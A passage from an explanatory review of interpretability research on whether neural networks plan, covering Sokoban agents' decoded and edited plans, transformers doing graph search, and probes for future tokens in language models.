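In a larger test of 1,000 episodes, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which adds 15 ticks, and decoded the arrows after each tick. The arrows matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 ticks. This doesn't show that the agent chose good routes, because any internal state that gradually settles and then controls behaviour would produce the same trend, even if it settled on a bad route.

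The corridor levels connect the extra ticks to better decisions. In each, a box stands beside a target at the corridor's entrance, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target loses the level. The researchers built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and recorded how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them:

| Corridor length | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
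|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking steps needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In decoded examples with the longest corridor, the agent's planned path grew backwards from the far box, one stretch at a time. When the path reached the entrance, the arrow at the first box changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way.

The agent reaches the right decision later when the corridor is longer, which is hard to explain with a fixed preference for or against filling nearby targets. This doesn't show that the agent compares complete alternatives, because a simple signal that spreads from the far box and means "keep this way clear" would produce the same delays.

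Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the arrows in their examples shifted to a route around it. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the arrows sometimes shifted to the shorter route and sometimes didn't change. The researchers suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them. If so, it checks more reliably whether a route is possible than whether a better one exists.

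### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues edited the arrows to test whether they control the agent's behaviour. They designed 25 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, then rotated and reflected these to make 200. In another 200 levels, a box can be pushed along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short option.

At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for *never* to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar length.

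| Edited layer | Agent takes long path | Random vectors | Box takes long route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, though for the agent's path the standard deviation across sets of vectors was more than 30 points. Only two routes are available, so many disturbances to the short one will send the agent down the other. The third layer gives the most convincing result for boxes, 80.6% against 4.1% for random vectors.

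When the researchers left out the *never* vectors and edited only the start of the long path, success fell sharply for the agent's path and less for the box routes. Much of the effect on the agent's path therefore comes from making the short path look unused. But the edit specified very little of the long path, and the agent filled in the rest. After a few steps, the decoded arrows ran along the long path towards the boxes.

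A further experiment made the agent play better. The researchers built 200 more levels with a blockable corridor, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. They then added a single arrow at the corridor's entrance, meaning that the agent would later step into it. This edit was highly successful at the second layer, where it led the agent to push the first box aside and solve the level. The arrow represented only the agent's own movement, but it changed what the agent did with a box that would have blocked its path. This is the best evidence in the study that one part of the plan constrains another.

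The intervention also shows that changing the represented plan changes the action the agent takes, not just an action's score. The chess results left open whether this would happen.

### Plans and patience appear together in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. This number was higher for copies with clearer arrows and for copies whose arrows improved most during the 15 extra ticks those steps provided.

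We would expect this if the agent uses the extra time to work on the arrows. But an agent early in training improves at nearly everything, so the two abilities could grow together without one causing the other. The result therefore supports the evidence from the interventions but adds little to it.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) followed a DRC agent through two billion training steps. They found that most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit later plateaued on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They suspect that the agent learns when to take extra time on its own, so it needs the added thinking steps less.

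### Testing the plan on hard levels

Bush and colleagues edited plans in small, purpose-built levels with two clear options. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to know whether the arrows also control behaviour in standard hard levels. Their probes read all three layers at a square. Fifty steps before a box moved, the box arrows already predicted its direction correctly at least 90% of the time.

They also used a more careful edit. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they changed the activations $h$ by the smallest amount that raises the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen level $\alpha$:

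$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's vector for that direction. If the score $p \cdot h$ is 4 and $\alpha$ is 30, the edit adds enough of $p$ to raise the score by 26. If the score is already above 30, it stays the same. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

Editing the arrow under a box made the box move in the chosen direction in 49.3% of about 24,000 cases, while editing the agent's own arrow worked in only 7.1%.

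Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the box edits tended to fail when they would have made the level unsolvable, for example by pushing a box against a wall when the box would later have to move away from it. They therefore also reported a best case, in which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock. By this measure, the box edits worked in 82.5% of cases and the agent edits in 20.7%. However, three independent tries with a 49.3% chance each would give at least one success 87% of the time, so the best case is not separate evidence that the agent resists bad pushes.

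For the agent's own path, the 7% is far below the 90 to 99% that Bush and colleagues reported, but the two groups measured different things. Bush and colleagues marked a whole path as unused, at every step, in levels where the choice of path was the main decision. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the current square in levels where the agent walks mainly to get behind the next box. If the agent plans box routes first and derives its walking from them, changing the walking plan alone should have little effect. Bush and colleagues had suspected this order from mistakes in the decoded plans. In a toy level with one box and two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues could also determine the agent's path by editing its arrows.

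The edits rarely lasted once the researchers stopped intervening. The agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. This may be because the researchers had edited only one square, while its neighbours still held the old route. A planner that kept re-evaluating its route would also behave this way.

### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though training penalizes every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They proposed that the agent does this to gain time to compute.

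They compared steps inside cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes. On hard levels, the box arrows had an F1 score of 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% elsewhere. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

The faster improvement during cycles is weaker evidence than it seems, because a worse plan has more room to improve. The score starts 49 points below perfect in a cycle and 32 points below outside one, and in both cases it gains about 2% of that distance per step. The lower starting score is more informative because it shows that the agent circles when its plan is poor.

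The best evidence comes from giving the agent extra time without cycling. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early cycles. The researchers also held the agent still just before a cycle, for the length of that cycle. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same course as in the original run for 30 steps or more. So for most cycles, only the delay seems to matter.

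Retraining gave a similar result. When the agent could wait and was penalized less for waiting than for moving, it replaced many of its circling steps with waiting, and the total number of idle steps stayed about the same.

Extra thinking time helps mainly by preventing greedy pushes. Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. On levels that the agent could solve only with these steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. The agent doesn't need to represent that it is stalling to behave this way, and a probe for whether it was currently in a cycle performed poorly.

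### Larger boards

The DRC agent can't normally play on a board larger than the ones it was trained on. Its grid layers would work at any size, because they apply the same rule to every square, but the final component that turns the grid into an action accepts only the training size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that component with simple probes that predict the next action at each square, and combined their predictions across the board. They fitted the combination on 3,000 ordinary levels and left the grid layers unchanged.

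The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions, including some with three to four times the area or the number of boxes. It solved 221 of 486 levels from the same collections that fit within the training size. The 13% success rate on the larger levels is modest, but many of them are also hard for people, and the agent had never trained on levels like them. One of the larger levels took 128 thinking steps.

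The transfer makes it unlikely that the agent relies on memorised boards. But on boards consisting of one long zig-zag lane, the agent succeeded up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 on, however much thinking time it had. A general method for extending a route should not stop working at a fixed distance, so something in the learned procedure fails to keep track of long routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the agent holds several complete plans at once or assigns a value to each. They tentatively concluded that it refines one plan instead of searching among many. Later work on the network's weights examined this question.

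### AI agents repeat the investigation

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used the study by Bush and colleagues as a test of automated research. They gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. The team worked in Station, an environment where several language models choose their own experiments and read each other's reports. The team had no web access and did not receive the original findings.

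Du and Chung, who was also an author of the original study, had divided those findings into 11 parts. The team recovered an average of 8.33 parts per run over three runs. It usually found suitable concepts to probe for but had more trouble with interventions. It also missed the finding that plans grow both forward from boxes and backward from targets.

This reproduction is partial and supports the probing results most. It tests the analysis of an already trained agent, not whether newly trained agents also learn to plan. The 2025 paper may also have been in the language models' training data, but memorization alone probably doesn't explain the score, since other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings.

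### Other networks and another game

The arrows don't depend on the standard DRC design. Bush and colleagues also found them in an agent with one layer and nine ticks per move, and in one with nine layers and a single tick. The nine-layer agent, which is close to an ordinary recurrent network, solved 5.3% more medium levels with thinking steps, while the one-layer agent gained only 0.8%. Taufeeque and colleagues examined a still smaller agent with one layer and one tick. It also walked in circles and improved its arrows over time, but its plans were accurate only over shorter distances.

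Both groups found arrows even in ResNets, feed-forward networks that compute each move from scratch and so can't continue a plan from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. Probes for box routes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path improved until about the sixteenth. The network seems to compute the boxes' routes first and then the agent's path. Editing the arrows also changed the network's route, most reliably in the first block. In the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the plan was no better after several moves than after the first, as one would expect without recurrence.

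There is little evidence from other games. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probes could barely decode the agent approach direction, which they had decoded well in Sokoban. After some experimentation, the team found that probes could predict which squares the agent would enter within the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost, and they changed a great deal as the agent played. These results rest on probing alone, and the team calls them very preliminary.

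Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits both the agent and the researchers unusually well. The whole board is visible, the rules never change, and each move affects only nearby squares. The network's layers also have the same shape as the board, so the team knew where to look for each part of a plan. In a network without that layout, a probe would have to read a whole layer at once, and researchers would first have to guess what the plan is about.

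## Has a complete planning algorithm been read out of a network?

A probe can show which route the Sokoban agent has planned after each tick, but not how the network computed it. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the DRC agent from the group's 2024 paper in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent has only 1.29 million parameters, and they describe the result as a partial reverse-engineering.

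### Channels that stand for directions

Each of the agent's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so the agent has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and found that many, which they call path channels, stand for a direction of movement. In a "box right" channel, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. Anyone who knows the channels' labels can read the plan from them without training a probe.

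By their count, 59 of the 96 channels are path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that mix several directions. Another eight extract the agent's next move from the plan, eight mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

The path channels also hold some information about timing, which a single map of arrows lacks. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down. A long-term channel stores the downward push until the first box has passed, and then a short-term channel stores it.

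### Weights that lengthen a path

A kernel is a 3 × 3 grid of weights. The weights determine how much the old values on a square and its eight neighbours count towards a channel's new value on that square. The network applies the same kernel at every square, so each kernel is in effect one rule for the whole board.

Plan extension kernels make paths longer. In a box-right channel, one such kernel adds a right arrow on the square to the right of an existing one. A second kernel extends a path leftwards, back from the target. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner. These have smaller weights, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it.

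For a single row of squares, and without the network's gates, turns and duplicate channels, the rule looks roughly like this:

$$r'(x) = \tanh\big(\alpha\, r(x-1) + \beta\, r(x+1) - \gamma\, d(x) + e(x)\big)$$

Here $r(x)$ and $d(x)$ are the strengths of the right and down arrows on square $x$. The weight $\alpha$ extends a path forwards and $\beta$ extends it backwards. The term $e(x)$ comes from the board, and is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. The term with $\gamma$ makes the stronger arrow suppress the weaker one, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism.

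### One board, tick by tick

A small invented board shows how these rules produce a plan. B is the box, T is the target, # is a wall, and walls surround the board.

```
. . . .
. B . #
. . # #
. . . T
```

The box can start towards the target by going right or down, but the way right is a dead end. If arrows spread by one square per tick, the plan develops as follows:

| Tick | Path to the right | Path down |
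|---|---|---|
| 1 | A right arrow appears on the box's square | A down arrow appears on the box's square, and a right arrow on the square left of the target |
| 2 | The path grows by one square and reaches the wall | Both pieces grow by one square and meet in the bottom row |
| 3 | The wall's negative value cancels the arrow beside it | The path is complete |
| 4 | The right arrow on the box's square weakens, and the down arrow suppresses it | Only this path remains |

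The third tick follows from the equation. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.6, the arrow behind the last square has strength 1, and the wall square has fallen to −1, then the two contributions are 0.6 and −0.6. The arrow beside the wall therefore drops to zero and no longer supports the one behind it. The same kernel extends paths backwards from targets and erases them backwards from obstacles, so the network needs no separate routine for backtracking.

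In the real network, a path can grow by several squares per tick because each layer can extend it by one square. One level in the paper has two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both appear in the channels at first, but during the agent's second step the winner-takes-all mechanism selects the route that starts with down, because the down channel reinforces itself slightly more. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

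The backtracking is visible in a larger level, 20 squares by 20. A path growing back from the target ran past the correct turning, hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. Negative values then spread back along that path, and a new path grew from the correct turning and connected with the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the wrong path survived, and the final plan led through the wall.

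### How much of the agent's play does this explain?

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels by erasing what a channel had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the channel from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The agent therefore stores its plan mostly in the path channels, although the others also contribute.

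Editing the channels to redirect the agent worked in 86.3% of cases for box movements and 53.2% for the agent's own movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. In all four figures, an attempt counts as a success if any alternative direction works. For boxes, the improvement over the probes is about as large as the margin of error.

The evidence for the backtracking account was less consistent. In 512 levels, the researchers looked for arrows that lost more than half their strength in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making that neighbour positive preserved the arrow in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels often come from competition between directions or from rules that avoid deadlocks.

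I think the most convincing test is a repair. The channels show that the agent fails on zig-zag boards of 16 × 16 and larger because arrows weaken as a path grows, and on a long route they fade out before the two ends meet. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zag boards up to 25 × 25. Much larger factors made the plans chaotic. A description that only summarised the agent's past behaviour would probably not have revealed which weights to change.

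Four more agents, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed clear competition between directions. The researchers labelled these agents' channels with an automatic method that agreed only moderately with the hand labels for the original agent (an F1 score of 73.7%).

The account is still incomplete. It doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. It also doesn't explain why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan. None of the percentages above measures how much of the agent's play the described algorithm would reproduce. One could measure this by writing the algorithm as an ordinary program and counting how often it chose the same moves as the agent.

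### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues think the agent's planning strongly resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". Bidirectional search is a standard method that explores from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet. With three options at each step and a solution ten steps long, searching from one end means considering up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while searching five steps from each end means considering up to 2 × 3⁵ = 486. This reading explains why the agent's paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, why several grow at the same time, and why a blocked path is replaced by another.

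Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search more strictly, requiring an algorithm to select the plan with the highest predicted value from several complete or partial plans. They tentatively concluded that the agent doesn't search, partly because of two negative results. A probe failed to find a representation of each plan's value, and the benefit of thinking steps didn't track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in a level.

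Neither result rules out search. A probe can fail because it tests for the wrong quantity, and a network that updates every square in parallel need not take longer when A* has more positions to examine.

The 2025 study found two routes represented at the same time and a mechanism that chooses between them, which the 2024 paper had looked for without success. However, the mechanism chooses in an unusual way. In one level, the researchers gave the agent two partly finished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The agent completed both and then chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one still had two, the agent chose the short one. Normally the agent takes short routes because they connect sooner, and no part of the plan seems to record their length.

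For the route of a single box, the agent generates alternatives and selects one, which is a limited form of search. The strength of an arrow serves as a crude evaluation, since obstacles lower it and a connection to the target raises it. But there is no evidence that the agent forms two complete solutions for all four boxes and compares them. For the full solution, the 2024 description of the agent repairing a single plan still fits better.

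### Backward chaining in a small tree

Unlike the Sokoban agent, a transformer has to compute each output within a fixed number of layers. Researchers have worked out in detail how small transformers do this on artificial path-finding tasks.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a network with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. The network received a 16-node tree as a shuffled list of connections, along with the root and a goal at the end of a branch, and had to output the path from root to goal one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

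Suppose the tree contains these connections, and the goal is H:

A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, C→G, F→H

The network starts at A and has to choose between B and C. Nothing about B or C themselves indicates which is right, so it works back from H:

- **Layer 1** joins up the connections. At the position of H in the list, for example, the attention head adds the information that H comes from F. It also copies the goal, H, to the last position, where the network will produce its answer.
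- **Layer 2** finds the connection that ends in H and copies its starting point, F, to the last position.
- **Layer 3** finds the connection that ends in F and copies C.
- **Layer 4** finds the connection that ends in C and reaches A, where the path currently stands. The next step must therefore be C.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this method backward chaining, and they call the heads that move up the tree "deduction heads". They tested their account with causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from a different input that should carry the same information. If the head in layer 2 carries only the identity of the node above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees in which that node is F. The swaps preserved almost all of the network's performance when the goal was at most five steps away. This test is stricter than ordinary patching because it checks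 what a component contributes as well as whether it matters.

With six layers, the network can climb five levels. For more distant goals, it also runs backward chaining from other nodes and stores the results at positions it no longer needs, such as commas. It then joins these results to the path from the goal. Replacing the stored results had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, very little effect at five steps, and a clear effect beyond that.

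The network also uses a heuristic that favours child nodes with children of their own, since a child without any can't lead to a distant goal. In a tree of only 16 nodes, a long path leaves few nodes for side branches, so the favoured child is often the right one. The researchers had to describe both the algorithm and the heuristic to account for the behaviour of even this tiny network.

Backward chaining in a tree is look-ahead, but it involves almost no search. Each node has only one parent, so there is only one path to follow back from the goal.

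### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a network with six layers and one attention head per layer to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. In their graphs, several connections could lead to the same node. When the training examples covered short and long searches equally and gave no advantage to simple heuristics, the network learned to solve almost any graph with up to 41 nodes, including some that required looking 20 steps ahead.

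They found that each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. On the chain A→B→C→D→E, A's position first stores B, and C's position stores D, each one step away. In the next layer, A's set grows to include C, and C's set grows to include E. When the network then merges these two sets, A's set includes E, which is four steps away. The reach can double in every layer because all positions merge at once, and each merge joins two stretches of path that earlier layers have already covered.

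To find the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and marked those that affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to determine which nodes each marked operation depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges connected the whole path to the answer. Almost all examples met this criterion in the trained networks, and none did in an untrained one. However, the method discards operations that don't fit the expected pattern, so it shows that the merging occurs but doesn't exclude other mechanisms. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may also use heuristics in some examples.

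### How far can a fixed number of layers look ahead?

If the first layer reads the connections, a network with $L$ layers can look ahead $L - 1$ steps when each later layer advances by one step, or $2^{L-1}$ steps when each later layer doubles the reach.

A network also needs layers for other work, such as comparing the results with the goal. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with $L \geq 3$ layers can look ahead $1 + 2^{L-3}$ steps while running a complete search procedure. This guarantee covers one particular design, so other networks may look further ahead.

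| Layers | One step per layer | Doubling after the first layer | Guaranteed by Ma and Sojoudi's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 | 9 |
| 8 | 7 | 128 | 33 |
| 15 | 14 | 16,384 | 4,097 |

The six-layer network of Saparov and colleagues looked 20 steps ahead, which is possible if each layer doubles the distance searched but not if each layer adds one step. Leela has 15 layers, so even one move per layer would take it well past the seven moves at which its look-ahead fades. But a chess move is harder to represent than a connection in a graph, and may need several layers.

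Reach can grow even faster with depth. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler question of whether any path connects two nodes. Each layer of their simplified transformer multiplies three copies of its input, two to set the attention weights and one to supply the content. This triples the reach with each layer, to $3^L$ steps after $L$ layers. They proved that this is the exact limit when the weights are non-negative. Trained networks with two and three layers were more than 99% accurate up to 9 and 27 steps respectively, and unreliable beyond that.

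### Where training fails

These limits describe what a network could do with suitable weights, but training often doesn't find them. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. Larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner but were no more likely to find the right one.

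The range of the training examples also limits what a network learns. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle searches of 13 and 14 steps but nothing longer, although doubling would have allowed much longer ones. Many of its merges didn't use the largest sets available, and its training didn't reward using them.

Training on examples that are too hard can even lead a network to learn the wrong method. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random graphs, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes, although two layers can handle nine-step paths, the longest in these graphs. The network had learned to guess from how many connections each node has. This guess works on graphs that are too large for the algorithm, so training on them reinforces it. When the researchers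 removed those large graphs from the training data, the same kind of network learned a method that also worked on the chains.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how far networks can learn to look ahead without easy examples to build on. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several equally long branches lead out from a centre and the network must pick the branch that ends at the target. Each network trained on branches of only one length. A small eight-layer transformer learned to look three steps ahead but not four. Fine-tuned versions of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, reached five. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 reached seven when given a few examples in the prompt. These figures are generous, because a network counted as succeeding at a given depth if it did measurably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

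Language models that had learned the five-step task could also solve some graphs that required up to eight steps, although the same models learned nothing when they trained on six, seven or eight steps directly. The models could therefore execute longer plans than they could discover through training. Xu and colleagues suggest that this reconciles their results with those of Saparov and colleagues, whose training mixed short searches with long ones. With mixed lengths, a network can learn to take one step, then two, and keep extending the same method, whereas with long branches alone it gets no useful feedback until every step works.

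Writing the steps down removes the depth limit because each new token adds another forward pass. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the branch, working back from the target, the models could handle 20 steps after only 20 training updates. But tracing a branch of a star involves no choices. Saparov and colleagues had their networks write out a search with dead ends and backtracking. Three layers were enough for this, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew.

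### Why small networks are easier to explain

Researchers had aids in the path-finding and Sokoban studies that they lack when studying a language model. In the path-finding tasks, they knew the correct answer and could guess which algorithms might produce it. Every node was a single token, so they knew where to look for information about it. They could also generate as many graphs as they needed, including pairs that shared exactly one relevant node. The Sokoban agent's channels had the same layout as the board, and many stood for a single direction.

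The work also grows quickly. Saparov and colleagues' method examines every attention weight in every layer. With 128 tokens and six layers of one head each, that is 6 × 128² = 98,304 weights per example, and the researchers must repeat much of the work for each input feature they alter. A model with 60 layers that reads 10,000 tokens would have six billion attention weights even with one head per layer, and large models have many heads per layer.

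Large networks also learn thousands of tasks at once, so the same components may serve several purposes and a clean algorithm may never form. Ma and Sojoudi note that large trained models appear to search only approximately, guided by heuristics. Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether language models use anything like backward chaining. Their detailed account of the small network covers only inputs that list the tree's connections from the bottom up, although the network had trained on lists in random order. With other orders, the network seemed to use similar mechanisms but store its intermediate results in different places.

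## Do language models choose a later word before writing the words that lead to it?

Small path-finding networks learn to look ahead because their task almost requires it. A language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, which is less demanding because many tokens follow easily from the few before them. It might therefore improvise, choosing each word to suit the previous ones without representing where the sentence will end.

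Rhyme is a good test of this. A poet who needs a rhyme for "grab it" can choose "rabbit" first and then write a line that leads to it, or start the line without a rhyme in mind and look for one when the last word is due. Either method can produce a decent couplet, so the finished text doesn't reveal which one the poet used.

### Next-token training can reward preparation

When a transformer predicts the tenth token of a text, its attention heads can read the vectors it computed at earlier positions. A computation at one position can therefore help with predictions at later ones, and training can strengthen it for that reason.

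Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out as a sum. Let $\ell_j$ be the model's error in the prediction it makes at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. Training changes the weights according to

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while the terms with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to help a later prediction. A text of 64 tokens has 64 of these present terms and 2,016 future terms, but the future terms may be small. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, Wu and colleagues found that the present terms had a larger combined effect than the future terms throughout training.

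Hanna and Ameisen mention another reason the incentive to prepare may be weak. During training, the model reads the true text instead of its own output. If it fails to predict *an* before *accountant*, the training text still supplies the *an*, so the mistake doesn't harm its next prediction. Next-token training therefore sometimes rewards planning but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to plan.

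### Decoding the words after the next one

Early studies tried to read later words from a model's activations. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", this model continues with "New York City". It computes the next token from the activation vector at "in", so that vector has to lead to "New". The researchers wanted to know whether the same vector also contains "York" and "City".

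Their simplest method used a linear map to predict a later token from the vector. Their best method transplanted the vector into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. They first used ordinary prompts, such as a request to hear more about something, and then trained an artificial prompt of ten vectors to extract as much information as possible. With the trained prompt, they recovered the token after the next one with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which guesses each token from the one before it.

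Accuracy was highest in the last layer for the immediate next token and in the middle layers for the token after it. In the prompt "Marty McFly from", one late layer already yielded the film title "Back to the Future" at the word "from". Accuracy on names of several tokens was similar or slightly lower, so names don't explain the whole result.

The 48% figure probably overstates how much information the vector contains. The test set included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Also, when the researchers tested for "York", they supplied "New" after the transplanted vector. Given "New", a capable language model will often write "York" without help from the vector, and a bigram baseline captures only part of that ability. A stricter baseline would transplant a vector from an unrelated sentence and supply the same "New". The linear maps were not given the preceding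 token, and they scored between 20% and 30% for nearly every type of token.

Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% where that confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Much of the text the method recovers may therefore be highly predictable anyway. Pal and colleagues didn't describe their result as planning.

### Predicting properties of a whole answer

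Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, made a stronger claim. They trained probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict six properties of the coming answer:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning
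- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would be correct

In eight models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, four base models and four fine-tuned to follow instructions, the probes did better than chance on all six. They also worked, less accurately, on prompts from datasets they had not been trained on. In a further comparison of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes for answer length and the story's animal were more accurate on the larger models within each family. The probes predicted answer length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

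Dong and colleagues define response planning as the presence of such predictable information, so by their definition the models plan. But several of these properties depend largely on the prompt. A broad question tends to get a long answer, and a hard maths problem needs more steps. A probe that detects how hard a medical question is can predict whether the model will get it wrong, but that doesn't mean the model planned the mistake. Comparing the probes with chance doesn't address this problem. They would need to be compared with a similar predictor that uses only the text of the prompt.

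Dong and colleagues also applied their probes while the model was writing. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle of the answer and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model forming a global plan, then choosing words locally, with the plan becoming clear again at the end. A simpler explanation is that the probes were trained on activations at the end of a prompt, and the model may store the same information differently in the middle of a sentence. They acknowledge that they haven't established whether the information influences the answer.

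Hanna and Ameisen checked this result with their animal-story experiment, in which swapping activations rarely changed the animal. On Llama-3-8B, which the original study also tested, their probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, close to the original result. The probe scored about 0.6 on two of the Qwen-3 models and below 0.5 on the others.

The swap covered all layers at once, so it removed whatever the probe had found at the last position. Yet in more than 70% of cases, the original animal didn't change. The intervention worked somewhat better on Llama-3-8B than on the other models, but it usually failed there too.

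The swap left the story's first sentence in place. If that sentence is set in a park, the probe and the model may each arrive at "squirrel" from the setting, independently and at different times. The text before the animal also shows little sign of preparing for it. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage, but "small" and "curious" would fit many other animals.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

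A model may use earlier information to write a later word without having computed it for that purpose. Wu and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes information for later tokens that doesn't help with the present one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes what is most useful for the present token, and this happens to be useful later as well. For example, a model reading a recipe might represent that the text is about baking because this helps it predict the next word. The same representation will help it fifty words later, even if training never encouraged it to prepare for that.

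To separate the two, they trained models "myopically". Later positions could still read the vectors from earlier ones, but training treated those vectors as fixed. An error at position 20 could change how the model used the vector from position 12, but not how it computed that vector. This removes every term with $j > i$ from the sum above, and so removes the incentive to pre-cache. Breadcrumbs remain, because a myopic model's earlier vectors still contain information that is useful at later positions. They call the difference in error between a myopic model and an ordinary one the myopia gap, and it therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

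They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a signal that determines which of two outputs is correct:

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p \\ x_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sine of $10x_n$ is useless at position $n$, but any of the next ten positions may need it. A transformer with two layers can compute each sine in the first layer as the number arrives, and then add up ten stored values in the second. If it waits, it has to compute ten sines at once in the little depth that remains. These are the errors after training, scaled so that always answering zero gives 1.26:

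| How often the model needs the sum | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
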